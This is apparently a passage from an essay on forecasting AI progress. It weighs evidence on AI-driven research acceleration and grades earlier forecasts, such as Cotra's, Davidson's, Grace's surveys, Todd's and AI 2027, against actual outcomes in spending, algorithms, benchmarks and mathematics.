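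The third is that staff exaggerate how much AI helps them. Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Tadepalli estimates that this corresponds to a labor uplift of about 1.3x, which makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

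The OpenAI answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 was already giving, and OpenAI's researchers may get less from AI than Anthropic's do. Tadepalli also thinks the true uplift is somewhat higher. Multiplying the top of that range by 1.24 gives about 1.4x. This matches METR's estimate when it included models from all developers, but is well below the 1.9x for Anthropic alone. So extra experiment compute and a small uplift explain the evidence only if the acceleration was near the low end of METR's results.

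Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind's newest public models have largely caught up, although its research automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If automated AI research were already decisive, the company with the best AI should be widening its lead. This is weaker evidence because, as Tadepalli acknowledges, companies may have better models that they haven't released.

Davidson accepts most of the case for an early SAR but doubts the case for what follows. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson splits the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings suggest that the first link is much stronger than Davidson had thought, but they provide less evidence about the second. Anthropic's acceleration is hard to reconcile with the view that extra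 labor barely helps unless training compute grows faster, but a compute shortage could still cap progress at several times today's pace.

Davidson concludes that progress may or may not keep accelerating after full automation. Automating AI research would make progress much faster in either case, but if progress doesn't keep accelerating, the gap between a SAR and superintelligence could be considerably longer than the November dates suggest. This uncertainty is a reason to give less weight to Davidson's simple model in the November table, which assumes continued acceleration.

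## Checking such forecasts against what happened

Nobody can yet check a forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but enough time has passed to check older forecasts. A date can be wrong because the forecaster misjudged how hard the milestone was, how fast effort would grow, or how much progress that effort would produce (the conversion). An error in effort or conversion affects the forecast for every later milestone, while an error about the difficulty of one task may affect no other forecast.

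### Finding the wrong estimate

Replacing a forecast's estimates with the real figures, one at a time, can show which estimate made the date wrong. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 thought that a milestone needed 1,000 times the total effort to date and that this total would double every year. The forecast would be 2030, but the milestone arrived in 2025. If total effort actually quadrupled every year, it had grown 1,024-fold by then, so the difficulty estimate was right and the error was in the effort forecast. If it doubled as expected, it had grown only 32-fold, so either the milestone was easier than it looked or each unit of effort produced more progress than expected.

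Other tasks help to separate those two explanations. If conversion was the problem, tasks across the whole field should be achieved earlier than forecast. If only this one was, the forecaster probably misjudged its difficulty.

Forecasts that come true need the same check. If the milestone had arrived in 2030 after effort had grown fourfold each year for ten years, it would have taken about a million times the original effort. The date would have been right only because large errors in the estimates of difficulty and effort growth canceled out.

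A milestone's difficulty stays unknown until someone reaches it, so for now we can check AGI forecasts only on effort and conversion. A single outcome also can't refute a probability. Davidson gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, and its arrival in 2030 would not prove that 8% was unreasonable in 2021. But we can already check the spending he assumed.

### Spending, chips and algorithms

In Davidson's cautious case, the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, up from $4.6 million for GPT-3. A comment under *Takeoff speeds update*, a rerun of Davidson's later takeoff model with newer data, cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Developers probably passed $100 million around 2023, about 13 years earlier than in the cautious case. In Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, AI revenue was high enough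 by 2023 to pay for training runs of more than $100 million, and Nardo counts this among the scenario's successes.

The aggressive case, $100 billion by 2036, has also been too slow so far. With steady growth toward that figure, the largest training run would have cost less than $100 million in February 2025, under a quarter of what GPT-4.5 cost. Chip prices have fallen about as expected. Davidson assumed that computation would become 100 times cheaper in 16 years, or 1.33-fold a year, and chips have historically improved by about 1.3-fold a year.

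The error in spending had little effect because Davidson's method gives low probabilities whatever people spend. His estimate rose only from 7% in the cautious case to 12% in the aggressive one.

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, which was too high by a factor of about 2.5, or roughly one year's growth. This slight overestimate of spending does not explain why her forecast put transformative AI decades later than most current forecasts do. Astral Codex Ten uses a 2025 report card by John Crox to identify the error that mattered.

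| Growth per year | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap in the second row. *Takeoff speeds update* gives a wider gap for Davidson's takeoff model, 2.5-fold against 12-fold, and algorithms would account for about half of that. Either way, developers spent roughly what Cotra expected, and the main error was greatly underestimating what that money would buy.

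Cotra had relied mostly on the ImageNet study's rate of 1.7-fold a year, which is well below threefold. She assumed even slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark but had no transformative model to test their ideas on. She also warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other input.

The threefold figure is uncertain, since the estimates discussed earlier run from 1.6-fold to 20-fold. If the 1.6-fold estimate is correct, Cotra was nearly right. I think the most useful criticism came from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs like this one. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

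### Separating difficulty from growth

*Takeoff speeds update* comes close to running the test directly by changing the growth rates and the difficulty in Davidson's takeoff model, first separately and then together.

| Inputs | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates for compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower difficulty | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

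The lower difficulty comes from a judgment that AI in late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% of tasks would take a millionfold increase in effective compute. Counting from what AI could already do lowers the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32.

In this breakdown, the growth rates alone move the forecast only to late 2034, although Astral Codex Ten attributes a revised date of 2030 to them. The rest of the shift depends on the 2.5% figure, which nobody measured. The essay treats anything from 1% to 10% as reasonable and acknowledges that the figure is hard to ground in data.

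In the essay's central scenario, AI would be able to do 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and 20% by the end of 2026. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026 and 26% in August. This measures how much research Claude led in practice, not how many tasks it was able to do, so the figures don't settle whether the scenario's dates were too early or too late.

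### When researchers expected specific tasks

Surveys about specific tasks are a better test of whether people can judge difficulty. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would manage each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and counted six tasks that AI managed earlier than predicted and six that it managed later. The researchers had correctly predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023.

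Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, mostly with different people. This time AI managed nine tasks earlier than the researchers had predicted and none later. Eight of the nine dates fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges.

The contrast is partly an illusion, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no task could have been late when Alexander graded it. Several of the nine tasks had already been done before the survey. An AI beat champion poker players in 2019, for example, but the researchers still gave 2027 as the date. However, ChatGPT managed five of the tasks three months after the survey, and the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

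The correlation between the order in which the researchers expected the tasks to be achieved and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers were therefore poor judges of which tasks were hard, as well as of the general speed of progress. If they had misjudged only the speed, the tasks would have arrived early but in roughly the expected order.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, no matter when they are asked. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the forecast date for the typical task moved three years later. The forecast date for machines that outperform people at everything stayed at about 2060, but Sarma and colleagues report that it then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047.

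The forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. The 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, and the 2022 group expected it in 2037. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, a million-dollar award offered for each of seven famous problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

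The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel did somewhat better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2040. That still implies a typical date in the 2030s, and helping is an easier test than solving. The experts also disagreed widely, which accounted for about half of all the variation in the panel's forecasts. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact by May 2026.

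### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd also scored forecasts from the previous 18 months by who made them. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast progress well.

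| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

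FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both benchmarks. He had not expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. This error about the overall pace explains why so many of his forecasts were low together. He also hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

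Forecasters can avoid the second mistake by extrapolating the odds of solving a problem instead of the percentage. During 2025, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 24% (odds of 0.32 to 1) to 40.7% (0.69 to 1), so the odds multiplied by 2.2. Multiplying them by 2.2 again gives a forecast of 60% for the end of 2026. Measuring the growth in odds from the 2% that models scored before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 gives 96% instead. The outcome was much closer to 96%, but someone forecasting at the end of 2025 would have had no obvious reason to choose that figure.

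Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that another group's median forecast for the same benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40%, very close to the actual 40.7%. But people who answered before the o3 announcement had done badly. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's score of 24% had already beaten their median for the end of 2025 before the year began. The group's final median was accurate in large part because people had just seen this surprise and raised their forecasts.

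Todd also misjudged difficulty. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between problems with known answers and problems that need new insight.

His forecasts did not all err in the same direction. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too optimistic. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

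### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 put dates on many measurable quantities, which makes it possible to estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 50% means things take twice as long as in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace at about 65% in February. By July, more data had raised it to about 75%. In August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging.

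| Metric | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the AI 2027 model. It grew at only 66% of the pace in the originally published curve, which contained an error. Compute was mostly on schedule, although Lifland and Kokotajlo thought in February that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5.

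The choice of average changed the result about as much as five months of new data did. The 65% came from averaging categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, with a median of 84%. The August count also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, so part of the later rise may come from leaving out earlier misses, such as the one on SWE-bench.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centers, while uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level. A co-author of AI 2027 replied that revenue, which does reflect practical use, had since overtaken the prediction. The AI Futures Project said its starting estimate of uplift had been too high. It had published AI 2027 before METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down, and it now thinks uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had assumed for the start of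 that year.

Dividing the time an event took in the scenario by the pace of actual progress gives the time it would take at that pace. AI 2027 was published in April 2025 and placed full coding automation around the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months, until December 2027, and at 75% it would take 28 months, until August 2027. Superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% or the end of 2028 at 75%.

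The 65% dates assume that the rest of the story runs at the same fraction of its predicted speed as the beginning. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they moved these dates later, to mid-2028 for coding automation and mid-2030 for superintelligence. The later chapters also depend on AI speeding up research, which was furthest behind schedule when the two wrote.

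### The August model's miss

According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's November estimate implied that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the AI 2027 forecast. Even with its most aggressive settings, their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%.

They couldn't tell whether the error came from the model's inputs or its structure, but some possible causes were already visible in August. Halstead noted in that month's update that the model's data on compute and staff dated from December 2025, and that he had since come to expect more investment in AI. He also mentioned rumors of untapped gains from initial training, which could put 2026 above the trend. Early test results suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on problems with checkable answers, sooner than the forecasters had expected.

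Assuming too little compute would be an error in effort, while underestimating research taste would be an error in conversion, because better taste yields more progress from the same chips. The December 2025 model may also be wrong. It gave later dates than AI 2027, and the largest single reason was that it assumed AI would speed up research less before it could automate coding. If METR is right, that correction went in the wrong direction.

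The measurement could also be too high. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3x, AI's own contribution would be only 1.24x, and the August model would look much more accurate.

If an event happens that a model gave a 4% chance, this should lower confidence in the model but not eliminate it. Suppose someone gave an 80% chance that the August model, with its 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up, was roughly right, and a 20% chance to an alternative model under which that speed-up had a 30% chance. If the speed-up is real, the chance that the August model is roughly right falls to 35%.

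### Steps that proved harder

Forecasts that were too early are also easy to find. In 2016, Ford said that it would have cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing services by 2021. It missed that date, and in 2022 Argo AI, the company that Ford and Volkswagen were funding to develop the technology, shut down. The industry had spent billions of dollars, so effort was not obviously lacking. The difficulty was in handling rare situations, because a car that copes with 99% of journeys still needs a driver for the rest.

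Grace's 2016 respondents expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020. Alexander found that it had done neither by 2023. Angry Birds was the only task to take longer than the upper end of the respondents' 90% range. The game seems unlikely to be harder than the tasks ChatGPT managed. Perhaps few people with large budgets tried very hard to win at it, in which case the respondents misjudged how much effort would go into the game rather than how difficult it was.

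The exact conditions of a prediction can also make a game much harder for an AI. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews a prediction about whether AI would play the card game Slay the Spire 2 as well as a top player with 50 hours of practice. To count, the AI must not have trained on guides to the game, and it gets about as much practice as the person. AI agents can play the game, but the review found no evidence that any had met that standard.

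Progress on coding benchmarks was also slower than expected in 2025. In the survey whose FrontierMath forecast was so accurate, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the best result was 81%. The same people were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, so they were not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI.

### Choosing which forecasts to remember

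People remember forecasts that failed spectacularly, which makes forecasters look worse than they are. Even if 20 forecasters are unbiased and their errors follow a bell curve, the most overoptimistic of them will typically be off by almost two standard deviations. Critics can make the whole group look foolish by quoting only that forecaster, or only the most pessimistic one.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) deliberately tracks the most publicized predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 predictions, and only one, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Someone who saw only this list would conclude that people overestimate AI, the opposite of what the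 forecasts about mathematics alone would suggest.

Deadlines also bias these checks. A prediction that AI will do something within a year can be proved too optimistic within a year, but a prediction that it will take until 2060 can be proved wrong before then only if AI does it sooner. A scorecard made up mostly of short-term predictions of fast progress will therefore make forecasters look too optimistic, while one made up of distant dates will at first make them look too pessimistic. Forecasts about the same period also tend to fail together. Todd's low scores for mathematics, coding and time horizons partly reflect one surprise, the faster trend since 2024, so they are not independent evidence that forecasters are too cautious.

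Complete records avoid some of these problems. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But it grades its own predictions, as Todd and the AI Futures Project do. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions compare influential models with what happened. Even a complete record is hard to judge without probabilities. The report's 48% hit rate would be impressive if each prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, but poor if each had an 80% chance.
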